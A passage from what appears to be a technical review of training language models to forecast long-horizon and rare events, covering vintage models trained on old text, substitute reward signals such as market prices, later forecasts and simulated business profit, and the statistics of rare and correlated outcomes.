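The nuclear result rests on only five "yes" answers, which came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The last two countries counted once for each year in which the study asked about them. The significance tests nevertheless treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases. Tetlock and colleagues also chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They acknowledge that the samples were small and the answers rushed, at about one country a minute. The scale allowed only multiples of 10%,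 and 65% of the answers were zero.

Participants also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. Most of those who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their longer forecasts by less than the compounding formula implies. With a constant 10% chance every five years, the 25-year forecast should be about 41%. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate. This suggests that training a model to keep its forecasts consistent across horizons might make them more accurate.

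Forecasters whose five-year forecasts were more accurate also seem to have lost accuracy more slowly as the horizon extended to 25 years. This is some evidence that skill carries over to longer horizons, but it comes from people whose shortest forecasts were five years long. It doesn't show that a language model trained on questions lasting a few weeks can forecast several years ahead.

### Models trained only on old text

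A model that knew nothing after 1930 could make 50-year forecasts today, and a program could score them immediately. Telling a modern model to ignore later events isn't enough, as the experiments with *TEMPO* showed. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and reached the same conclusion. Researchers have therefore begun training "vintage" language models, which learn only from old text.

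*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. This improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

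This is only a rough measure of foresight. A description of a moon landing may score as surprising because the model gave the landing a low probability, or because the text uses words that were rare in 1930. The levelling-off could mean that events 80 years ahead are no harder to foresee than events 40 years ahead, or that the language is equally unfamiliar in both cases. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting changes with model size and horizon, but they haven't yet published scores for probability forecasts.

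The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the language model, talkie, called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Such answers are hard to score. The answer about war came without a stated probability, and it wasn't necessarily a bad forecast, because a well-informed person in 1930 might also have thought war unlikely.

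Leakage is also a problem for these models. Old books may have modern introductions or footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern AI systems also helped turn it into a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations with it.

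*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking its model, TypewriterLM, about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff counts as leakage. The test works only if the model can also answer questions about earlier events, because a model that can answer few questions of any kind would appear free of leaks. The test also can't distinguish a leak from a successful prediction. An exact date or name is almost certainly a leak, but a correct "yes" to whether another great war would follow could be either.

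For now, vintage models are also too weak to show how well a current system would forecast decades ahead. Talkie scores lower on standard tests than an identical model trained on modern web text with the same amount of computing, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes only about half the gap. Poor scans are one likely cause. In one experiment, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

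## Signals used in place of an outcome that has not arrived

*FutureWorld* keeps the wait for outcomes short by using only questions about the next day. For slower questions, a trainer can reward the model for matching something available before the outcome, such as a market price, a later forecast or a simulation result. Each substitute depends on an assumption about how it relates to the real outcome. If that assumption fails, a model can score well and still be wrong.

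### Market prices

If a betting market on the tram line sells "yes" shares at 62 cents, a trainer can reward forecasts near 62% without waiting for the line to open. Levy did this with the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. He trained three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and gave them a short news summary for each question. For a market price $m$ and a forecast $q$, the reward was

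$$m \ln q + (1-m)\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = m$.

A market price is a less noisy target than an outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, the outcome is always at least 30 points away from the right forecast, while a good market's price might be 5 points away. But errors in outcomes average out over many events. The average of $N$ outcomes has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.21/N}$, which is below 5 points once there are more than 84 similar events. If the market always errs in the same direction, averaging its prices leaves the error at 5 points. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using prices when there are few similar events and outcomes when there are many.

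Levy measured how much noise in the target answers hurts training, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a model received a higher reward the closer its answer was to the correct one. In another, a program treated the correct answer as a probability and replaced it with 0 or 100 at random, so that 70 became 100 seven times in ten. In a third, the model was rewarded only for using the right format. After 512 problems, correctness was about 0.75 with exact answers, 0.65 with random ones and 0.675 with format rewards alone. Training on random targets was usually worse than training with no information about the answers.

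This experiment probably overstates the problem with outcome rewards, because Levy's training kept the division by the standard deviation. Also, most studies that trained successfully on outcomes used thousands of questions.

These are the average scores on the market questions, where higher is better:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
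| Qwen 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

After training, all three Qwen models overtook Claude, but a constant forecast might have beaten Claude too. Answering 50% every time scores −0.69 whatever the prices are, which is better than the untrained Qwen models did. If the average price was between about 9% and 15%, answering every question with that average would have matched the trained models. Levy doesn't report the average price or test a constant forecast.

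Levy noticed that all the models stopped improving at about the same score regardless of size, and suggests that the short summaries limited them. Longer summaries helped Claude much more than the trained models. But the measure also limits the scores, because even a perfect copy of the market scores below zero unless every price is 0 or 1. At a price of 10%, for example, the best possible score is −0.33.

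A model trained this way gets the most reward by matching the market price, even when the price is wrong. If traders give the tram line a 62% chance when its true chance is 40%, the model gets the most reward for forecasting 62%. Random mistakes can average out over many questions, so the model could in principle beat individual prices, but it will learn any mistake that traders make consistently. Levy scored his models only against prices, so his results don't show how well they predicted events.

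Prices are also least reliable for distant events, when a substitute for the outcome would be most useful. Suppose an event five years away has a 95% chance of happening, and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in five years is worth 78 cents today, so a "yes" share is worth 74 cents and a "no" share is worth 4 cents. At any "yes" price between 74 and 96 cents, neither share is worth buying, so nobody profits by correcting the price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) simulates such markets with language models as traders. In pilot runs, the traders with low risk tolerance put most or all of their money into outside investments, and the researchers dropped them from the experiment.

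Some methods combine market prices with outcomes. According to Lee and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues accepted any forecast that lay between the market price and a value 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, they accepted forecasts from 60% to 75%. This limits the effect of a surprising outcome, but the trainer still has to wait for the outcome.

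### Later forecasts as targets for earlier ones

Suppose a model gives the tram line a 60% chance in January, 75% in April and 90% in July, and the line opens in August. An outcome reward compares all three forecasts with 100%, and can't do so until August. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, instead moves each forecast towards the next one:

$$q_t \leftarrow q_t + \alpha\,(q_{t+1} - q_t).$$

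Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that each update closes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, January's forecast rises from 60% to 63% as soon as April's is available. April's rises from 75% to 78% in July, and July's from 90% to 92% when the line opens. The trainer would get a similar effect with a language model by rewarding January's rollouts for forecasts close to 75%.

Scoring an early forecast against a later one works if the later forecasts are right on average. Suppose that in January a rail line has an even chance of passing its brake tests by April, and that it has a 90% chance of opening if it passes and a 30% chance if it fails. The right forecast in January is then 60%. The April forecast will be either 90% or 30%, which averages 60%, and it varies less than the outcome does (a variance of 0.09 compared with 0.24).

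Lee and colleagues simulated a similar two-stage event and found that a later market price can be a better target than the earlier price or the outcome, particularly with a moderate number of similar events. Where no market exists, they suggest using the model's own later forecast. They didn't train a model on either target.

A model rewarded for matching its own later forecasts could score well by answering 60% in January, April and July, whatever the news. Only comparing the last forecast with the outcome would reveal the mistake. Over many projects, outcomes correct the July forecasts, which then correct the April forecasts, which in turn correct the January ones. Lee and colleagues also propose using later forecasts as targets for vague questions, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. Such a question never resolves, so nothing would correct a mistaken belief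 that the model held throughout.

The trainer must also treat the later forecast as fixed. If the model were rewarded for making July's forecast match April's, it could learn to ignore new evidence. Consistency checks between questions need no outcomes, but they have a similar weakness. A model that answers 50% for every event and 50% for its opposite passes the check that the two probabilities add up to 100%.

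### Agreement with other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team of forecasters expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters, using questions that later resolved. Forecasters randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as those assigned to be scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method works for people answering questions that resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends it for long-range scenarios, where nobody can yet check whether it works equally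 well.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn the idea into a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns a payment based on the final forecast $r$:

$$r \ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}},$$

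where $q_t$ is the forecaster's own report and $q_{t-1}$ is the one before it. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.167 if the market closes at 80%, and loses money if it closes at 50%.

The final forecast is used in place of the outcome because the last forecaster has seen the most information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all forecasters reason perfectly and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that their private evidence is independent given the outcome, so that two forecasters don't share the same mistake.

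If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything, which discourages empty agreement. Forecasters can still profit from a false answer if they coordinate on it. Suppose they agree to report 99% regardless of the evidence. The first to move the forecast from 50% to 99% earns 0.64, and anyone who later honestly reports 50% loses money.

Rewarding agreement can also encourage bad answers when no one plans to deceive. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert paid for agreement has a reason to answer Florida. In their essay-grading example, two graders who judge quality agree 58% of the time, while two who measure length always agree, even though length has nothing to do with quality. They propose asking experts for both their own answer and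 the answer a less informed person would give, and paying more for the expert information.

The few experiments with self-resolving markets have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes one in which such a market predicted the share of black balls as accurately as an ordinary market did. The review suggests that participants may not have understood how the two markets differed, in which case they may not have responded to the incentive. In a second experiment, from 2012, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

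A trainer could apply the same idea to a language model by comparing each rollout with the median of the others, but copies of one model are a poor substitute for independent forecasters because they share training text and often use the same articles. If seven of eight rollouts treat a tram test run as the public opening, the eighth gets the worst score even though it interpreted the article correctly.

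Leaving each rollout out of its own target also prevents a report from affecting the answer used to score it. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) studies markets that pay all advisers according to a shared record built from everyone's reports. He proves that when advisers have overlapping information, the gain from honesty shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows. Scoring each adviser against a record built without their own report keeps the gain constant, but it does not correct mistakes the advisers share.

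### Scoring the reasoning

A trainer can score a forecast's reasoning as soon as the model writes it. UniPat AI's Echo system does this with rubrics, lists of criteria for judging an answer. Machine Heart's article *Echo*, which relays the company's claims, describes rubrics that give 1 to 5 points for features such as identifying specific causes and combining them into an explanation.

Echo uses real outcomes to choose its rubrics. A language model proposes candidate rubrics, and the system ranks forecasting models by their rubric scores. It then compares this ranking with the models' ranking on resolved questions, and revises the rubrics to bring the two rankings closer together. It does this separately for each subject, such as politics or sport.

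The method assumes that the traits that distinguish good forecasting models from bad ones also distinguish good rollouts from bad ones within a single model, which may not be true. For example, stronger models may both forecast better and write more polished explanations, but teaching a weak model to polish its explanations won't improve its forecasts.

The search can also find rubrics that match the leaderboard's order only by chance. UniPat's leaderboard covers 12 models, so if the system tried 200 rubrics unrelated to forecasting skill, about five would still reach a rank correlation of 0.59 with that order. Testing the chosen rubrics on models left out of the search would expose these matches, but the article doesn't mention such a test.

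UniPat's model, EchoZ-1.0, led the company's own leaderboard in March 2026 with an Elo rating (based on head-to-head comparisons) of 1034.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1032.2. On the standard Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons. The company claims that EchoZ got a better Brier score than the market on 63.2% of political questions. Exaggerated forecasts often win single comparisons, so a high win rate doesn't prove that a model forecasts better. The article doesn't compare the model with and without rubric rewards, so the effect of those rewards is unknown.

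*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) looks for patterns of reasoning in human forecasters' written explanations and mainly reports how those patterns correlate with accuracy. It also includes a randomized experiment, in which a short course in probability led forecasters to use more statistical reasoning and more facts. When the analysis didn't adjust for the length of the explanations, the course also appeared to increase several patterns associated with worse accuracy, such as relying on gut feeling. A longer explanation has more room for every pattern, good or bad, so a model rewarded by a rubric might improve its score just by writing more.

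### Early indicators of a late result

Early results can also stand in for late ones. The café owner's adviser could wait three years to see whether the second shop survives, or look at its takings after three months. Economists call a combination of such early indicators a surrogate index. To build one, a trainer uses older cases to estimate

$$h(s) = E[Y \mid S = s],$$

the average late outcome $Y$ among cases whose early indicators $S$ had the values $s$. The reward for a new case is then $h(s)$, which the trainer can calculate as soon as the indicators are available.

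The key assumption is that the action affects the late outcome only through the indicators. Once the indicators are known, learning which action was taken must not change the prediction. The relationship between the indicators and the late outcome must also be the same in the new cases as in the old ones.

Suppose 80% of past cafés with high takings in their third month survived for three years, compared with 40% of the others. A model recommends selling everything at half price for the first three months. This raises takings above the threshold, so the reward doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The true chance of survival stays at 40%, or falls because the discounts use up cash. Including profit in the index would catch this, but training would still favour any other action that improves the indicators without helping the café.

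*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) reports a training run that failed in this way. The model buys produce for a simulated wholesaler. The researchers first trained it on one decision, how many onions to reorder each morning, and scored each order by its immediate effect on profit margins. Training raised this score, but the business's profit over 90 days fell.

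The onion score left out costs that appeared elsewhere in the business. Suppliers charge delivery fees unless the whole order is large enough, old stock loses value over several days, and all purchases draw on the same cash. The score also encouraged orders that were too large. In early prototypes, the warehouse turned away up to 306 cases of produce in a quarter because it had no room. Bansal and colleagues chose the score by hand instead of estimating it from past results, so this wasn't a test of a surrogate index, but a surrogate index has the same problem if it doesn't track later profit.

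### Simulated businesses

Bansal and colleagues then rewarded the model for the simulated quarter's final profit. A simulation can cover 90 days without a 90-day wait, and its final profit includes the late costs that the onion score left out.

The simulator, SMB Bench, puts a language model in charge of buying 18 to 20 perishable products for a wholesaler. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the model can learn about earlier days only from the business records and its own notes. It also decides whether to cover shortages for the wholesaler's six restaurant and catering customers with emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. In some versions, customers who receive incomplete deliveries order less over the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce a customer's orders by two-thirds.

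Across 859 runs by 16 models, only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. A program based on wholesalers' usual practices made $10,795.

Many models correctly diagnosed a problem in their notes but failed to act on it. Nine of the models ran 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortages. In 69 of these quarters, the model wrote that its own incomplete deliveries had reduced orders, but it then protected all six customers within three days in only 12. A rubric that scored the notes would have rewarded all 69 diagnoses, including the 57 after which the model did not protect every customer in that time.

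To train Qwen3.8-27B, Bansal and colleagues took a simulated quarter that another model had already played and restarted it from a morning near its end. Qwen played the rest of the quarter four times with the same random events, so only its decisions, not luck in demand or deliveries, could explain why one continuation did better than another. Each continuation earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise.

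They chose this simple reward after trying one based on dollars, which counted a run that broke down because of a technical error as a loss of about $65,000. Like a large penalty for an unreadable forecast, this gave the other three continuations large positive advantages even when they had done badly. Over four updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%. With the simpler reward, 94% finished, but the two training methods also differed in other ways.

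The 0-or-1 reward ignores the size of a gain or loss. A strategy that gains $100 60% of the time and loses $10,000 the other 40% earns a higher reward than one that gains $5,000 50% of the time and otherwise breaks even.

The trained model didn't show this problem in the final test, which used a business it hadn't seen. It lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, compared with three for the untrained model. It cancelled its protection of customers an average of once per quarter, down from 5.8 times. Its average loss was $4,495, compared with $5,984 before training. The $1,489 improvement has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. Training was also very short, with 64 continuations over four updates.

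Whether such training helps a real business depends on how well the simulator's rules match that business. Bansal and colleagues fitted hourly demand to public retail data and consulted working wholesalers, but used no private company records. They also selected situations in which delayed effects had a substantial cost. Both versions of Qwen had instructions to protect every customer from the first day, which makes sense if shortages drive customers away. In normal quarters, where customers didn't react to shortages, the trained model lost an average of $3,557, partly because it kept paying for that protection. GPT-6 Astra made $5,218 in the same conditions. A simulator that exaggerated customers' reactions would teach a model to make this mistake in a real business.

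Unlike a hindsight rating of simulated consequences, the reward in SMB Bench needs no judge, because a program calculates the profit.

### Which signals real outcomes eventually correct

The substitutes differ in whether a real outcome ever corrects them:

| Signal | How a real outcome can correct it |
|---|---|
| Market price | Traders who are wrong lose money at resolution, which may improve later prices |
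| Later forecast | The outcome corrects the last forecast and, through it, the earlier ones |
| Other forecasters' reports | It can't, unless some of the questions also resolve |
| Rubric | Resolved questions help choose the criteria, but don't check each piece of reasoning |
| Early indicators | Late results from older cases set the index, and new ones can update it |
| Simulated profit | It can't, unless someone compares the simulator with a real business |

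A trainer can check any of the forecasting signals by storing the rollouts and scoring them again when their questions resolve. The check should measure how often the substitute signal and the outcome reward give the same rollout the higher score, averaged over many questions because single outcomes are noisy. For a ten-year question, the trainer must wait ten years to do this. Until then, the trainer can test the substitute only on questions that resolve sooner, where market prices are more reliable and early indicators have less time to diverge from the outcome.

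## Rare events, chance and correlated outcomes

Even when outcomes arrive on time, there may be too few to learn from. Chance affects every outcome, so a worse forecaster can outscore a better one for a long time. How long depends on how rare the events are and whether they share causes.

### How many outcomes it takes

Take a series of events that each have a true chance $p$. One forecaster always reports $p$ and another always reports $q$. If $z$ is the outcome, the second forecaster's Brier score is higher by

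$$D=(q-z)^2-(p-z)^2=(q-p)(q+p-2z).$$

As shown earlier, the average of $D$ is $(q-p)^2$. The standard deviation of $z$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the standard deviation of $D$ is $2|q-p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Averaging over $N$ independent events divides this by $\sqrt N$. The expected gap between the forecasters therefore reaches two standard errors when

$$N=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}.$$

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on events with an even chance. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities, and still has a 2% chance over 400. MacKay once won a World Cup forecasting tournament of 64 matches by an average of 0.002, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

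The table applies the same test to three cases under the Brier and log scores.

| True chance | Other forecast | Outcomes needed, Brier | Outcomes needed, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 400 | about 395 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,600 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 16,000 | about 20,000 |

In both rare cases, the number in the Brier column corresponds to about 16 occurrences of the event. If 1,600 events each have a 1% chance, a forecaster who reports 2% gets a better Brier score than one who reports 1% only if more than 24 of them happen.

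Using the log score doesn't reduce the number of outcomes needed by much. For small errors it gives the same formula, and for a forecast of double the true chance it requires about a quarter more outcomes. If the true chance is 2% and the other forecaster reports 1%, the log score requires fewer, about 2,500 compared with 3,100. When every event has the same chance, both scores depend only on how many events happen, so they differ only in the count at which they switch from favoring one forecaster to favoring the other.

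In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain why no other score could do much better. Neyman and Pearson proved that when two forecasts are fully specified and one is correct, the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The difference between the forecasts' log scores is the logarithm of that ratio.

The log score helps when a training set mixes rare and common events, because it gives errors on rare events more influence on training than the Brier score does. Under the Brier score, the average penalty for reporting 60% when the true probability is 50% is 10,000 times the penalty for reporting 0.2% when it is 0.1%. Under the log score, it is about 66 times as large. Paleka and colleagues give an example of the problem with the Brier score, using 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base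 rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets a Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, gets a better score of about 0.10.

### Questions that share a cause

The formula counts independent outcomes, but many forecasting questions depend on the same underlying event. Forecasts made in September 2024 about US policy in 2025, for example, depended heavily on who would win the presidential election. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation $r$, then $N$ of them carry as much information about the average rate as

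$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. This number never exceeds $1/r$, however many questions the trainer adds.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether the visible coins all have a two-thirds chance of heads or all have a one-third chance. A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden result should give each visible coin a 50% chance of heads. The correlation between two visible coins is 1/9, so a thousand flips provide no more information about that 50% than nine independent flips would.

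The honest forecast of 50% earns an average log score of −0.69. A forecaster who assumes the hidden coin landed heads and always answers two-thirds earns −0.64 if that is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. The honest forecast scores better on average over both possibilities, but the trainer sees only one of them. If the hidden coin landed heads, answering two-thirds earns more reward on average, and training on thousands more flips will reinforce that answer.

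Recent forecasts of AI progress may be an example of this. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

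A hundred such questions might cover test scores, revenue and release dates, but the answers all depend on how quickly the underlying models improve. If progress was faster than anyone could reasonably have expected, the forecasters made closer to one mistake than a hundred. Alternatively, their method may be wrong for AI, perhaps because they rely too much on past rates of change. Either way, a model rewarded on these questions will learn to predict faster progress. This will help if the forecasters' method was wrong, but it will hurt if the period was unusual and progress returns to its earlier pace.

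Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, with a different forecast date for each, so that one election or pandemic can't dominate all the results. Training needs the same variety, but backtests offer little. Correlated outcomes also distort the choice between models. A developer who tests twenty versions on the same year and keeps the best may keep the one that made the luckiest guess about that year's main event.

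### Events that never happen in the training data

If a fatal collision has a 0.1% chance of happening on any given tram network in a year, a training set with 500 independent questions about such collisions has a 61% chance of containing no collisions. When it contains none, a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score every time, and every comparison between rollouts favours the lower forecast. The data would also be compatible with a much higher risk. Even if the chance were 0.6%, all 500 questions would resolve "no" about 5% of the time.

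The model also has to try the right answer and be rewarded for it often enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in a puzzle world where a familiar rule could stop working. When the right action was rare, the model in each training run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a model learned the action was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action succeeded. With about 35 such groups, the model had an even chance of learning it.

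If a warning proves right on one question in 1,000, getting 35 winning groups would take about 35,000 questions, even if every group included a rollout that gave the warning. The figure of 35 may not hold for a large forecasting model, because the models in the experiment had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold changed with model size and training settings. But the number of successes, rather than the number of questions, should matter for forecasts too, and a large dataset may contain very few successes.

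The resolver's mistakes can also outnumber the real events. If 0.1% of questions should resolve "yes" and the resolver gets 1% of answers wrong, it records "yes" for about 1.1% of them, and about ten in eleven of those are errors. A model trained on these answers learns to forecast 1.1%, and adding questions only makes it more confident in that figure. Such error rates are realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite 1–5% for one automated resolver.

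Training mainly on catastrophes that happened rewards false alarms, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, one forecaster makes the best use of the available information and another adds a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, their average squared errors are 0.67 and 6.96 respectively. But when only the highest 5% of outcomes are scored, the exaggerating forecaster has the lower average error, 1.61 against 2.12.

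Public judgment has the same bias. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning people about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

A trainer can overrepresent catastrophes in the training data and correct the model's forecasts afterward if the sampling rate is known. Suppose a dataset has 10 crises and 10,000 quiet years, and the trainer keeps every crisis but only 100 of the quiet years. The model learns a crisis rate of 9%. Dividing its odds by 100 restores the correct average of about 0.1%. Training takes less compute this way, but the model still has only 10 crises to learn from.

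A different score doesn't remove the shortage of outcomes either. MacKay describes a score for earthquakes, $z\ln q+1-q$, which is proper but treats "yes" and "no" differently. For small probabilities it is almost the same as the log score plus one, so it needs about as many outcomes as the log score does. Lerch and colleagues tested proper scores that give extra weight to extreme values. In simulations where one of the forecasts was correct, the weighted scores generally didn't detect the better forecast more often than unweighted scores did.

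### Precursors, pooling and decomposition

A trainer can get more outcomes by using precursors, which are more common events that sometimes lead to the rare one. Tram drivers pass red signals far more often than trams collide, so a model can practise predicting these errors. It is still hard to estimate how often a passed signal leads to a collision, because few collisions are on record. The link may also change, as with any substitute for the real outcome. For example, automatic brakes could prevent most collisions without reducing the number of passed signals.

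The trainer could pool similar events from different places, but even with 300 independent tram networks, collecting 16,000 yearly outcomes would take 53 years. Railways and buses could be added, but their risks differ, and the model would need enough accidents of each kind to learn those differences. Lee and colleagues raise the same difficulty with elections. US presidential elections happen only every four years, and elections in other countries add more cases but take place in different circumstances.

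Pooling works best for events that are rare for each organisation but common across many organisations together. A single company may see few serious supply-chain disruptions, but a model can learn from those that affect others. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) report that a language model they trained on the outcomes of such disruptions substantially outperformed GPT-5 on accuracy, calibration and precision. This is good evidence for pooling infrequent events, though it doesn't test whether the model could forecast a disruption unlike any in its training data.

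Decomposition splits a rare event into steps that are common enough to score separately. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Its explanation was that several things would all have to go right, including developing treatments against more than 200 viruses, finishing trials in time and persuading people to use the products. Medical trials and product launches happen every year, so a trainer could reward forecasts about them long before 2040.

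Each step's probability must be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose a tram's main brake and emergency brake each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail on one day in a million. But if ice often disables both, the emergency brake might fail on one in ten of the days when the main brake does. Both would then fail on one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often. To estimate that one in ten, the trainer needs records of days when the main brake failed, which make up only 0.1% of the data. Decomposition also misses any route to disaster that nobody thought to list.

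Researchers have another option when they can rerun the system that produces the event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model gives a rare, harmful answer. The method repeatedly shifts computation towards unfinished answers that seem closer to becoming harmful. Suppose one answer in 100 reaches a dangerous halfway point, and one in 100 of those becomes harmful. Ordinary sampling then finds one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, while sampling from the halfway point finds one in 100. Researchers can multiply that rate by the rate of reaching the halfway point to get the overall rate.

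Another approach extrapolates from smaller samples using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes using it to predict how the risk of failure grows when a model is deployed widely. The prediction depends on the sample's pattern continuing beyond the sample. Forecasters of world events can extrapolate from past records in the same way, but they can't rerun history from just before a financial crisis.

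### The comparison with next-word prediction

Some supporters of outcome rewards argue that noise isn't a serious obstacle, because language models already learn from noisy targets. In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next word and receives the log score for the word that follows. Sometimes that word is a typo, and the model loses points for a good prediction. Over many words these losses average out, especially if the trainer shrinks the updates as training goes on.

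This argument is right in principle. The log score is proper in both cases, and training on a few thousand outcomes has improved several forecasting models. By the formula above, 10,000 independent outcomes are enough to detect an error of two percentage points on events with an even chance, but not to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

Next-word prediction has far more training data than forecasting does. The vintage model talkie learned from 260 billion tokens, while the largest forecasting set described so far has roughly 110,000 questions. That gives talkie over two million times as many targets. A word that appears once in a million tokens would appear 260,000 times in its training text. Each word also gives the model a direct correction, whereas a forecasting outcome gives only a single score for a whole rollout.

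The targets in a large body of text are also more varied. Neighbouring words depend on one another, but the text comes from millions of documents on different subjects, written in different years. Forecasting questions from the same 20 months share the same elections, wars and interest rates. Smaller updates can average out independent errors, but they can't teach the model what would have happened if an election had gone the other way. The comparison supports outcome rewards for common, varied events, but gives little reason to expect such rewards to work for catastrophes.

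### How predictable the world is

More outcomes can reduce a forecaster's errors but can't remove the uncertainty in the events themselves. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining error comes from that uncertainty. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, another Astral Codex Ten post, describes Daniel Reeves's argument that forecasters may already be close to the limit. In a 2010 study he co-authored, prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models on sports and 6% less on films' box-office revenue.

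The post's author sees about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. The author argues, in part, that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. Markets on sports beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 in Brier score, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 in tournaments mostly about geopolitics.

This comparison exaggerates the difference in predictability. If 18.8% of questions resolve "yes", as in the earlier Metaculus tournament, a forecaster who knows nothing about individual questions and always answers 18.8% would score about 0.10 better than one who always answers 50%. That would be three-quarters of the professionals' advantage. Results in sport are closer to even, so a base rate helps much less.

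A better reason to expect further progress is that more skilled forecasters can already partly predict events that look unpredictable to others. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI forecasters also have faults that developers can probably fix. *Telling the Future* notes that they can't always read web pages that people can, and that they sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

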